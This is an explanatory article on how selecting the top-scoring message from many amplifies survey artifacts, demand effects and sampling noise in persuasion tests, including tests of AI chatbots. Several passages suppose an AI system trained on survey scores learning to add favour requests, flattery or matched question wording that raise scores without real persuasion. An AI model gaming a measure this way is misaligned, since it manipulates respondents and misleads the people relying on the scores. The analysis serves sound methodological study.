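# How selecting among many messages amplifies small survey artifacts in measured persuasion

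## What a survey test of a persuasive message measures

Message testing means showing persuasive messages to samples of people and then asking for their opinions, to find out which messages change minds. Campaigns, charities and advertisers test leaflets and slogans this way, and researchers now use the same method to measure how persuasive AI chatbots are. Most testers then use the scores to decide what to produce. Someone who has tested fifty leaflets will want to print the one that scored highest, and someone with an AI system can train it to write messages that score well.

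Each score, though, combines real changes in opinion, survey artifacts, and chance in who took part. A *survey artifact* is a change in answers caused by the way the survey elicits them, as when people give the answer they think the researcher is hoping for. A small artifact does little harm in an ordinary experiment, but it can do a good deal more when somebody searches many messages for the highest score, mostly for statistical reasons.

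### A test from start to finish

The basic tool is the survey experiment, in which a researcher randomly assigns respondents to see different things and compares their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from luck, so differences in their answers reflect what they saw plus some random noise, as *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains (EGAP, a network of governance researchers).

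In a large recent study from the UK, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and skilled humans argue for policy positions with thousands of online participants. Each participant first rated a policy stance on three 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text conversation, usually with an AI or human partner who argued for the stance. Participants in the control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

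Suppose the persuasion and control groups start with the same average score, and their averages end at 62 and 50 respectively. The *treatment effect* is then 12 percentage points (pp). In the actual study, the researchers also adjusted for each person's starting score, and estimated the effect of a conversation with an AI at about 14 pp.

The same design works for written messages. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), nearly 8,000 readers gave their stance on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. The control paragraphs were about topics such as coral reefs and lighthouses.

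The control group is there because answers drift even when nobody is arguing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), a test of models trained in stages to persuade, has a nice instance. Answers in the neutral control condition moved by 0.056 on the study's scale, and answers after a chat with GPT-4 moved by 0.055. Anyone who looked only at GPT-4's before-and-after figure would have credited it with some persuasion, when the control group moved just as far. (The most heavily trained model managed 0.185.)

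*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had no control group that went without a persuasive chat. The 12.6-point shift it reports after such a chat is therefore a raw before-and-after change, which includes any drift in answers that would have happened anyway. The study tested whether disclosing the chatbot's intent weakens its persuasive effect. The design was adequate for that, because any drift shared by all the groups cancels out when they are compared.

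Asking people for their view before the message as well as after it makes the estimate of the message's effect more precise. People's views on a policy differ far more than any message moves them, and the first answer lets the researcher account for those differences. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs with and without repeated questions across six studies. Both designs found much the same effects, but asking twice measured them with substantially better precision.

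However, Orne (1962) remarked in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* that anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change. Control participants also answer twice, so the effect of repetition alone cancels out, but they get no hint of which way their answers should move.

### How answers can move when opinions don't

Orne illustrated how far people will go for an experimenter with a request for five push-ups. Acquaintances who had agreed to do the experimenter a favour asked "Why?", while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" He argued that participants try to be good subjects by working out what a study is for and, often without quite realising it, helping to confirm its hypothesis.

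A *demand effect* is the change in survey answers that occurs when participants guess what the researcher wants and respond accordingly. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, distinguish it from the Hawthorne effect, where people behave differently because they know someone is watching, and from social desirability, where people give the answer that looks respectable regardless of what the researcher hopes. Mummolo and Peterson also found little sign of demand effects, on average, in online surveys.

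Persuasion tests still seem like a natural setting for demand effects. A participant who has just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot arguing for a wealth tax knows which answer would count as a success, while a control participant who talked about gardening does not. Subtracting the control group's answers therefore doesn't remove the demand effect. A World Bank blog post on impact evaluation likewise counts telling researchers what they want to hear as a demand effect only when the behaviour changes with treatment.

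The size of the effect may also vary from message to message, since a blunt sales pitch gives a clearer cue to the study's purpose than a page of statistics does. A clearer cue doesn't necessarily produce a bigger effect, because Orne suspected that participants who see the purpose too plainly overcorrect in trying to be honest, so the bias may even change sign.

Demand is the best-known artifact, but others could also differ between messages. One is acquiescence, the tendency to choose "agree" or "yes" more readily than "disagree" or "no", which a message might increase by leaving people tired or confused. Another is the wish to look consistent, which keeps people at their first answer, or to look reasonable, which moves them a few points after several arguments they couldn't rebut. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* tested whether asking the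 same people repeatedly would anchor them to their earlier answers or give them a chance to revise, and found evidence for revising. This is slightly at odds with the nearly identical results that Clifford and colleagues got from the two designs.

A message can also change how people read the question. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* recounts the classic case, a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews they said the course had helped. The researchers explained that participants' idea of what counts as dogmatic had shifted. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) compares the problem to measuring one group in miles and the other in kilometres, so that the difference between their averages may mean nothing.

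Selective dropout can also distort the results. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that people quit online studies at rates that vary with their assigned condition. If the readers a leaflet annoys most quit, the leaflet will look more persuasive than it is. In the UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues lost roughly 4 to 5% of participants after matching them with a partner, and the rate differed by condition in two of the four studies. The AI's advantage over humans held up under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left, so dropout did not explain it. Dropout could more easily explain a one-point difference between two leaflets.

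The amount of artifact in a result depends on the *instrument*, meaning the whole measuring procedure (question wording, timing, setting and type of outcome). Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seemed instead of asking their opinion of the policy. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion, partly because of social desirability.

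### Splitting the score

Now take a whole pool of messages, all tested with the same instrument, and number them. The score of message *i* splits up like this:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{overall average} + T_i + A_i + E_i$$

The overall average is the mean treatment effect across the pool, including any real persuasion and any survey artifact that the messages share. The other three terms describe how message $i$ differs from that average, and each can be negative. $T_i$ is the extra *genuine persuasion*, the real difference between what people think after reading this message and what they think after reading a typical one. $A_i$ is the extra survey artifact. $E_i$ is *sampling noise*, which comes from chance in which people saw this message and which were in the control group.

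More respondents make the noise $E_i$ smaller, and a tester with enough money can make it as small as they like. With about 500 people in each group, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could estimate the difference between two of their conditions to within about 2.4 points either way. That margin falls with the square root of the sample size, so it would have been about 7.7 points with groups of 50 and about 0.8 with groups of 5,000.

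Surveying more people does not remove $A_i$. If a leaflet's wording reveals which answer the researcher wants, it will reveal it to the next thousand people too, and the average will converge to $T_i + A_i$. Repeating the same survey reproduces the artifact along with the persuasion. The survey measures the sum, but the tester wants only $T_i$, because only a real change of mind stays with participants after the survey.

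The boundary between $T$ and $A$ is not perfectly sharp. Orne thought participants mostly play along without knowing it, and a person who says something agreeable may come to believe it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, disclosing a chatbot's intent halved the measured shift. The warned participants may have resisted the arguments, or some may have been persuaded as much as anyone but didn't want to admit it to a researcher who had just told them what the chatbot was trying to do. The scores are compatible with either explanation, or with some of both. Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect an effect of AI conversations months later, which is hard to explain by politeness alone. That is good evidence that real persuasion happened, but it doesn't show how much of the first day's score was artifact.

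### Why a shared artifact cannot change the winner

In a hypothetical example, three leaflets for the same policy have real effects of 8, 7 and 6 pp, and the sample is large enough to eliminate noise. In the first survey, an artifact adds 5 pp to every leaflet's measured effect. In the second, the artifacts are −2, 0 and +2 pp respectively, which average to zero.

| Leaflet | Real effect | Score with +5 for all | Score with −2, 0, +2 |
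|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Fairness | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Safety | 6 | 11 | 8 |

The first survey overstates every leaflet's effect by 5 points, but the best leaflet still scores highest because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. In the second survey, the average effect is exactly right, but the worst of the three leaflets scores highest. Choosing the right message therefore depends on the *spread* of the artifact (its standard deviation across messages) rather than its average. In the second survey, that spread is twice the spread of the real effects.

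The arithmetic assumes that the parts add up, which is not quite true on a 0–100 scale. Someone already at 95 has little room to move up, so an artifact that adds five points for one audience may add two for another. Even so, comparing messages with each other removes whatever they share, just as comparing with a control group removes whatever the treatment and control groups share. The only artifact left is the part that differs between messages.

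Most research on demand effects estimates the average effect, because that is what threatens an ordinary experiment with one treatment and one control group. But demand effects can vary widely even when their average is small. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which pooled studies in which participants were told what the researcher expected, found a small average effect, but the likely range for individual effects ran from a large push towards the hypothesis to a moderate push away from it. Those effects come from different experiments, not from rival messages in one survey, so they can't be plugged into the equation above.

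### Ways of going after the highest score

The simplest selection method is *best-of-n*, which means producing *n* candidate messages, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. A campaign that tests twenty slogans and prints the top scorer is doing best-of-20. The top score tends to rise as *n* grows.

Surveying people about every candidate message is slow and expensive, so developers train a *reward model*, an AI model trained on past messages and their scores to predict the score of a new one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained one on 56,283 conversations. At each turn of a new conversation, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted score. This is also best-of-n selection, but it uses predicted scores instead of responses from new survey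 participants.

*Reinforcement learning* changes the AI system that writes the messages as well as the choice of message. The system produces messages, people or a reward model score each one, and training adjusts the system's parameters to make messages like the high scorers more likely. After many rounds of this, the system may write things that it would almost never have written at the start.

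In each case, a point of $A_i$ counts exactly as much as a point of $T_i$. Fifty leaflets for the same policy may well persuade about equally, and then even a modest spread in their artifacts could account for most of the difference there is to select on. A component too small to notice on average could then determine which leaflet is selected. This would hardly matter if messages differed a lot in how well they persuade and very little in their artifacts.

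## Average demand effects and how they may differ between messages

Researchers have measured the average size of demand effects many times, and it is usually small. They have hardly studied how much the effect differs between persuasive messages, which is what matters when choosing the most persuasive one. The work on averages still gives a rough idea of how far a cue can move people's answers and which kinds of cue move them.

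### Telling participants the hypothesis

Mummolo and Peterson reran five well-known political science experiments and told some randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. In one, people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version stressing the group's right to free speech, which normally makes readers more willing to allow the rally. The other four were about partisan news sources, the names on job applications, the use of force against democracies, and welfare recipients.

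If participants like to help researchers, those who know the hypothesis should produce a bigger treatment effect than those who don't. The quantity to estimate is therefore a difference between two treatment effects:

$$\text{change due to demand} = \text{effect among the informed} - \text{effect among the uninformed}$$

More than 12,000 people took part, recruited through Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and the survey company Qualtrics. The researchers gave some participants only a hint about the hypothesis and told others explicitly what it was. In one survey, they told different groups to expect opposite results. None of this made the treatment effects reliably larger.

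Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On MTurk, the bonus increased the treatment effect by 14 pp for a question about attacking a country that is developing nuclear weapons, and by about 5 pp for a question about welfare. Among the Qualtrics respondents, it had no detectable effect. The effect of the bonus thus varied with the question and with who was answering.

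The effects are small partly because many participants didn't absorb the hypothesis. Without being told it, 33% picked the correct hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, stating it explicitly raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points, so many participants failed to recognise a hypothesis they had read a few minutes earlier.

Mummolo and Peterson also worked out a pessimistic case for ordinary experiments, in which nobody reveals the hypothesis. Participants who had guessed the aim of one experiment showed a treatment effect 6 pp larger in the next one than participants who hadn't. That difference could easily have been chance (its standard error was 4 pp). If it was real and entirely due to demand, then demand would inflate the average effect by 0.38 × 6, or a bit over 2 pp, because about 38% of participants had guessed correctly. The researchers rounded this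 up to 3 pp and subtracted it from 40 effects in an earlier set of survey experiments. Only two of the effects lost their statistical significance. They concluded that demand was unlikely to mislead anyone except in studies of very small effects, but the difference between two good leaflets is often that small.

### Bounding the bias by exaggerating it

Researchers can't directly observe the demand effect already in an experiment, but they can deliberately add another. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did this with tasks such as the dictator game, where a participant gets some money and decides how much of it to give to a stranger. They told some participants that they expected them to give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected them to give less.

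Call the average gifts under these two instructions $a^+$ and $a^-$. The gift that people would choose if they had no wish to please the researcher, $a$, should lie somewhere in between:

$$a^- \le a \le a^+$$

The same trick works for a treatment effect. The lowest plausible effect comes from pushing the treatment group down and the control group up, and the highest from doing the reverse. With 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, this gives

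$$a_1^- - a_0^+ \;\le\; a_1 - a_0 \;\le\; a_1^+ - a_0^-$$

In one task, people alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes, either for a small payment per point or for no extra pay. With mild instructions, the estimated effect of pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. With more forceful instructions, it was between 0.23 and 1.21. Even the wider range excludes zero, so a wish to please the researcher can't explain why people pressed the keys more when they were paid per point.

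The method works only if people, on the whole, don't do the opposite of what the researcher asks. De Quidt and colleagues checked this by having people do the same task twice, the second time with a forceful request. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move, and 5% moved the other way.

The bounding method also requires the added cue to be at least as informative as the cues already in the study. De Quidt and colleagues think even a mild statement of what the researchers expect meets this condition in a typical study. That is plausible when participants can learn little about the aim from the study itself, but less so in a persuasion test, where a long argument for one side may already have made the aim plain. A sentence about the researchers' expectations would then add little, so the bounds could be too narrow.

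### Weak hints and explicit requests

About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments covering 11 tasks. The weak cue was a statement like "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will give more". The strong cue was the request "You will do us a favor if you give more". For the weak cue, the gap between $a^+$ and $a^-$ averaged 0.13 standard deviations and ranged from about zero to 0.29 across tasks. For the strong cue, it averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06.

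These standard deviations describe how much answers vary across people, not across messages. When Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) repeated the dictator game with the weak cue in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, gifts out of a dollar had a standard deviation of about 25 cents. If answers on a 0–100 opinion scale have a similar standard deviation, about 25 points, the weak gap is about 3 points and the strong gap is about 15. Each gap is between a push up and a push down, so a push in one direction moves answers by about half as much, roughly 1.6 points for the hint and 7.5 for the request.

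It isn't obvious why the request worked so much better. When participants were asked afterwards which result the researchers wanted, their answers were similar after either kind of cue, so the request did not give them a better idea of the direction. The paper's model treats the request as making people more certain of the researchers' aim. They may instead have known the aim equally well in both cases but cared about it more when somebody had asked them for a favour. The two explanations have different consequences for chatbots, whose aim is usually plain from the start.

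### Trying to break a result on purpose

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use the favour request to change an experiment's conclusion. Such a researcher would ask the treatment group for low answers and the control group for high ones, so that both requests help hide a real effect. They tried this on four standard findings from behavioural economics, with 236 students and about 750 people from each of two online platforms, MTurk and Prolific.

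The requests did not eliminate or reverse a real effect in any of the three groups. In one task, students could donate part of $20 to a food bank, and the researchers doubled some of the donations. Doubling increased the amount the food bank received by $7.65 without any requests, and by $6.20 when the requests pushed in the opposite direction. The online participants moved their answers by only 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations in either direction, so the gap between answers under the two requests was about 0.2, compared with 0.6 in the earlier experiments. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that this may be due to changes in the participant pool since 2016–17, or to differences in design or quality control.

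People deciding whether to wait a week for extra money normally choose about the same whether the earlier payment would arrive today or tomorrow. In the large online samples, opposite requests in the two conditions produced a statistically significant difference between them. The same can happen with two equally persuasive leaflets. If only one contains an appeal that shifts respondents' answers, a large enough survey will show a statistically significant difference in its favor.

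### Opinions and economic games

Most of these tasks were economic games, where pleasing the researcher can cost participants money. Changing an answer to an opinion question costs nothing, so demand effects might be larger there. However, de Quidt and colleagues found that participants in the dictator and investment games responded to the cues about equally whether the money was real or imaginary. In the key-pressing task, though, the favour request had about 3.5 times as much effect on unpaid participants as on paid ones.

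The closest evidence on opinions comes from Woodley and colleagues, who ran three experiments with 2,252 experienced Prolific participants. In the third, participants rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards the average person on their own side of politics, then did so again after seeing a series of images that flashed by too quickly for most people to recognise. The researchers told one group that the images were designed to increase warmth, another that they were designed to decrease it, and a third that they were not meant to affect it. The average change was less than a fifth of a point in every group, and the margins of error were consistent with a demand effect of at most about one point.

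This result suggests that stating the aim of a study has very little effect on people's reported attitudes. In the same team's dictator game, 57% of participants cued to give more thought the researchers expected large gifts, compared with 14% of those given no cue. The average gift was 35 cents with the cue and 32 cents without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Across all three experiments, the researchers could rule out average demand effects above 0.2 standard deviations.

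Woodley and colleagues used no favour requests or bonuses, though, and they caution that more forceful cues might have larger effects. The images also gave participants little reason to change their minds, and around 70% of participants didn't expect them to affect other people. None of these studies tested a favour request on an ordinary policy question. Mummolo and Peterson's bonus comes closest, with effects ranging from zero to 14 percentage points.

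In a recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) judge the potential impact of demand to be limited and say that good design is normally enough to deal with it. That seems right for most experiments. But good design mostly means not giving people a reason to respond as they think the researcher wants, for instance by using neutral language and not revealing the hypothesis. In an earlier review, *Experimenter Demand Effects*, Vesterlund suggests that these precautions probably help explain why researchers have found so little evidence of demand effects. A persuasion test measures the effect of the message itself, so the researcher can't rewrite it in neutral language. If an AI system writes the messages and trains on the scores, there may be nobody trying to keep demand low.

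### A small average can hide a large spread

These experiments all estimate the average response to a fixed cue, but selection depends on how much $A_i$ varies across messages, and especially on how large $A_i$ gets in the most extreme ones.

In a hypothetical set of 20 leaflets, 19 have no demand effect. The last one ends with a personal plea to support the policy, which adds 8 pp to its score. The average demand effect is 8/20 = 0.4 pp, too small for any of the experiments above to distinguish from zero. But the standard deviation across leaflets is about 1.7 pp, and someone who picks the highest-scoring leaflet is quite likely to pick the one with the plea.

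None of these studies measures how much demand effects vary between rival persuasive messages, and no other study seems to. The closest available figures come from *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which combined 252 estimates from 52 studies. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations. The standard deviation of effects was 0.28 between studies and 0.18 between estimates from the same study.

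The figure of 0.18 is more relevant because estimates from the same study have more in common. It would be 4 or 5 points on the 0–100 scale used above. That is probably too high for a set of leaflets. Estimates within a study can differ because the researchers changed the cue or the outcome, while rival leaflets share a survey question and usually much of their argument. Most participants were also students taking part in person, and Woodley and colleagues report that effects were smaller online.

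Some indirect evidence suggests that scores don't vary much between broad styles of persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four AI strategies, some of them personalised or interactive, and all four changed attitudes compared with a control group. But PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that the personalised messages and interactive chats did no better than a single generic message. Unless differences in real persuasion and in artifact happened to offset each other, neither differed much between the strategies. This is mildly reassuring about artifacts, though less so if real persuasion varies just as little. Averaging over a strategy also hides any differences between individual messages within it.

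The gap between weak and strong cues gives a rough idea of what a search could find. With the same conversion to a 0–100 scale, de Quidt and colleagues' participants moved about 6 points further when asked for a favour than when given a hint. In the later experiments by Winichakul and colleagues, the total effect of the favour request was only 2 to 4 points, not much more than that of the hint in de Quidt and colleagues' study. So rewording one sentence may have changed the effect by anything from almost nothing to 6 points. A search through thousands of messages would try many more wordings and could find a stronger one, though a direct request may already be close to the limit of what people will do for a stranger.

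### If everybody already knows the aim

There is a good argument that none of this should matter much for chatbots. In an ordinary survey experiment, as Mummolo and Peterson point out, participants can help the researcher only if they work out which part of the survey is the experiment and guess what other people are seeing. Most don't manage it. When a chatbot openly argues for a wealth tax, the aim is obvious, so participants should respond to it about equally for each chatbot. The demand effect would then cancel, like the constant 5 pp in the earlier leaflet example.

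De Quidt and colleagues propose a correction based on the same idea. They give the treatment and control groups the same cue, so that both groups have the same belief about what the researcher wants and the bias cancels. Their model also shows when this fails. In slightly simplified form, the demand effect of message $i$ is

$$D_i \approx r_i \times b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is how sure participants are about which answer the researcher wants, from 0 for no idea to 1 for certainty. The other factor, $r_i$, is how far they would move their answer if they were certain. When the aim is obvious, $b_i$ is close to 1 for every message and can't create differences between them. The demand effect is then about $r_i$, and it cancels in comparisons between messages only if participants would move their answers equally far for each one.

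The key-pressing task shows that $r_i$ can vary. The paid and unpaid groups got the same explicit request, yet the unpaid group responded far more. This is a limited precedent for messages, because people already working hard for money have less room to speed up, and two leaflets about the same tax don't differ in that way. For messages similar in tone, the assumption of equal willingness may be roughly right.

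Participants may also resist the message. Woodley and colleagues mention a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they thought the researchers wanted to link it to gaming. Resistance also cancels if every chatbot provokes it equally. If only pushy chatbots provoke it, their scores fall, and the variation in $A_i$ will tend to favour gentler messages when someone picks the highest score. That might be welcome, but it could still lead to choosing a message that persuades less.

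### What could make the artifact vary anyway

A message can include a request for a particular answer. "It would mean a lot to me if you reconsidered your rating" contains no argument about the wealth tax, but it resembles the favour request that moved answers about four times as far as a statement of what the researchers expected. The participant already knew the chatbot's aim, so the sentence affects $r_i$, the willingness to help, and not $b_i$. A campaign would probably be embarrassed to print such a request on a leaflet, but training a system only on survey answers does not discourage it.

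Flattery and friendliness could have a similar effect. Woodley and colleagues suggest that their participants may have ignored the cues because they were anonymous, had little at stake and had no personal connection with the experimenter. A chatbot that remembers what someone said about their children and praises their thoughtful objections could supply some of that connection. People might then report a few points more agreement out of courtesy. But people also listen more carefully to someone they like, so friendliness may increase real persuasion too, and researchers can't separate the two effects from the score alone.

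A message could also repeat the wording of the survey question. Suppose the question asks whether "the government should introduce an annual tax on wealth", and one leaflet ends with those words while another ends with a story about a hospital. The first leaflet makes it easier to see which answer fits the message, even for people who weren't paying much attention. Inattention was one of the main obstacles to demand effects in Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, and the matching words would partly remove it. This could make $b_i$ vary even in a leaflet test, where the aim may be less obvious than in a chat. The first leaflet's advantage might disappear if the question described the same policy in different words.

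No experiment has measured how much any of these features adds to a persuasion score. Their effect on the spread would depend on which messages are in the pool. Twenty leaflets by the same careful copywriter may contain no pleas, and their demand effects may be nearly identical. A few thousand messages from an AI system told to try anything will be more varied, and some will probably ask for a favour.

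## Sampling noise and the winner's curse in message testing

Suppose a campaign tests 100 leaflets that all persuade equally well and contain no pleas or flattery to distort the answers. Their scores will still differ, because some leaflets happen to reach more people who already liked the policy. The campaign will print the leaflet with the highest score and expect it to do as well again, but that leaflet beat the other 99 only by chance.

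This is an extreme case of the *winner's curse*, in which the top scorer's measured effect tends to exceed its true effect. A leaflet picked at random is as likely to have scored too high as too low, but the top scorer probably won partly because it scored too high. In tests of a realistic size, luck can account for most of the winner's lead. Luck also limits how strongly picking the top scorer favors either genuine persuasion or survey artifacts.

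### How high the top score should be

Assume for now that $T_i$, $A_i$ and $E_i$ each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) around zero, that they are independent of each other, and that one message's values reveal nothing about another's. Artifacts may well not follow a bell curve, which matters a good deal in a large search. If the three spreads are $\sigma_T$, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_E$, the spread of the scores is

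$$s = \sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Dividing each score's distance from the average by $s$ turns the scores into *standard normals*, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $z_n$ be the expected value of the largest of $n$ standard normals. Then the top score should exceed the average by

$$\text{expected lead of the winner} = z_n \times s$$

To find $z_n$, write $\Phi(x)$ for the chance that one standard normal falls below $x$. The chance that all $n$ of them do is $\Phi(x)^n$. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest one, and averaging over that density gives

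$$z_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve itself. The result is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The lead therefore grows slowly: testing ten times as many messages, 1,000 instead of 100, raises it by only 29%.

### What the lead consists of

A message that scores 4 points above average probably has a little of everything in its favour: some extra persuasion, some extra artifact and some luck. With bell curves, the expected amount of each is proportional to its variance (the square of its spread). Among messages that score $x$ points above average, the mean value of $T_i$ is

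$$E[T_i \mid \text{score is } x \text{ above average}] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{s^2}\,x$$

The same rule holds for the winner. The tester chose it by looking only at scores, and the other messages' scores contain no further information about this one's $T_i$. Putting in the winner's expected lead, $z_n s$, gives

$$E[T_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_T^2}{s}, \qquad E[A_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_A^2}{s}, \qquad E[E_{\text{winner}}] = z_n\frac{\sigma_E^2}{s}$$

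Because the spreads are squared, an artifact with half the spread of genuine persuasion contributes only a quarter as much to the winner's lead, which is fairly reassuring for message testers. But in a test so noisy that sampling error has a larger spread than genuine persuasion, squaring increases the share of the winner's lead that comes from noise.

### A hundred messages with 200 respondents each

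Take 100 messages and show each one to 200 people, whose answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. The noise in each message's average is then $25/\sqrt{200} = 1.77$ pp. (All the messages share one control group, so its noise can't change the winner.) Suppose the spread of genuine persuasion is 1 pp and the spread of the artifact is 0.5 pp. The total spread is

$$s = \sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2 + 1.77^2} \approx 2.09 \text{ pp}$$

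and the winner should look about $2.51 \times 2.09 \approx 5.2$ pp better than the average message. About 1.2 points of that are genuine persuasion, 0.3 are artifact and 3.7 are noise. If the average message has an effect of 5 pp, the tester will see a winner at about 10 pp that really persuades people by about 6, assuming there is no artifact in the average itself.

The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes.

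| Respondents per message | Winner's lead (pp) | Genuine persuasion | Artifact | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 8.5 |
| 200 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

With more respondents, the winning message's measured effect is smaller, but its genuine persuasive effect is larger. The survey artifact also grows, staying at a quarter of the genuine effect.

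Asking people's opinions before they see a message reduces sampling noise, much as recruiting more people would. If the correlation between first and second answers is 0.8, accounting for the first answer cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 25 points to 15. A test with 200 people per message is then as precise as one with about 560 per message who answer only once.

A tester with a fixed budget also has to decide how many messages to test. If the example's 20,000 respondents were spread over 1,000 messages, with 20 people each, the winner would look more than 18 pp better than average but really be only about 0.6 pp better. With 20 to 40 messages, the winner's true advantage would be almost 1.4 pp, slightly more than with 100. Testing more messages helps only if the tester can also afford enough respondents for each one.

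### How much real campaign ads differ

The 1 pp spread in the example is roughly in line with the best data on real ads, though perhaps slightly too large. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns commissioned from the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video ads, all for Democratic candidates or against Republican ones, and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive included every test that met the researchers' criteria, so campaigns couldn't leave out disappointing results.

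The raw scores overstate how much the ads differ, because they include noise. In their meta-analysis, Hewitt and colleagues essentially estimated how much the scores would vary by chance given the number of respondents, and attributed the remaining variation to real differences in the ads' effects. The table shows the results for vote choice on a 0–100 scale. The 2018 spread is 1.4 pp, from the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, rather than the 1.5 pp in the article's text.

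| Elections | Average effect (pp) | Spread (pp) | 95% interval for the spread | Respondents per ad | Rough reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 | 479 | 0.61 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.85 | 348 | 0.11 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 717 | 0.12 |

The last column is a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that would return in a fresh sample:

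$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

The calculation uses the published spreads and sample sizes and assumes, as in the running example, that voters' answers vary by 25 points. If they varied more, the reliabilities would be lower. In the running example, $R$ is 0.29.

These experiments tested about four ads each on average, so $z_n$ is only about 1. The spread of effects within a single experiment was 1.26 pp in 2018 and 0.33 pp in the 2020 presidential race. With those spreads, the top-scoring of four ads in 2018 should have looked about 1.7 pp better than average, and a bit less than 1 pp of that advantage would replicate in a new sample. In the presidential race, the top-scoring ad should have looked about 1 pp better than average, and only 0.1 pp would replicate, so Swayable's presidential clients may have been choosing their ads more or less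 at random.

Hewitt and colleagues nonetheless calculate that testing is a good investment. On average across the three sets of elections, the standard deviation of ad effects was 51% of the mean effect, so an ad one standard deviation above average would be about one and a half times as effective as the average ad. They simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to produce each ad and $2.50 for each respondent, and that would gain one vote for every $200 of advertising without testing. Such a campaign should spend about 10 to 13% of its media budget on testing. With a budget of $1 million, testing would add 1,581 votes to the 5,000 the campaign would gain without it. With $5 million, testing would add 15,197 votes to 25,000.

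These figures assume that differences between ads shrink in the same proportion as their average effect when the ads run on television. The researchers had to divide the survey effects by about 100 to match estimates from real elections. The figures also assume that the whole spread is persuasion. The meta-analysis removed sampling noise but not artifacts, so the spreads in the table are spreads of $T_i + A_i$. If the artifact's spread were half that of genuine persuasion, as in the running example, a fifth of the chosen ad's calculated advantage would exist only in the survey. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that demand effects could distort their estimates, but they think this is unlikely to undermine their conclusions.

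One result in their data could be a sign of an artifact. Research assistants coded the ads for features such as tone, messenger and emotion, and in 39 comparisons only one feature, how "pushy" an ad was, predicted its effect consistently from one set of elections to another. In both sets of 2020 elections, pushier ads did more for the candidate's favourability rating, but not consistently more for vote choice. A pushy ad makes it obvious which answer its makers want, and a warmer rating is easy to concede. But favourability may also be easier to truly change than vote choice, and one consistent result in 39 could be luck. The assistants also didn't agree very well about which ads were pushy (the corrected agreement score is 0.22, where 1 is perfect).

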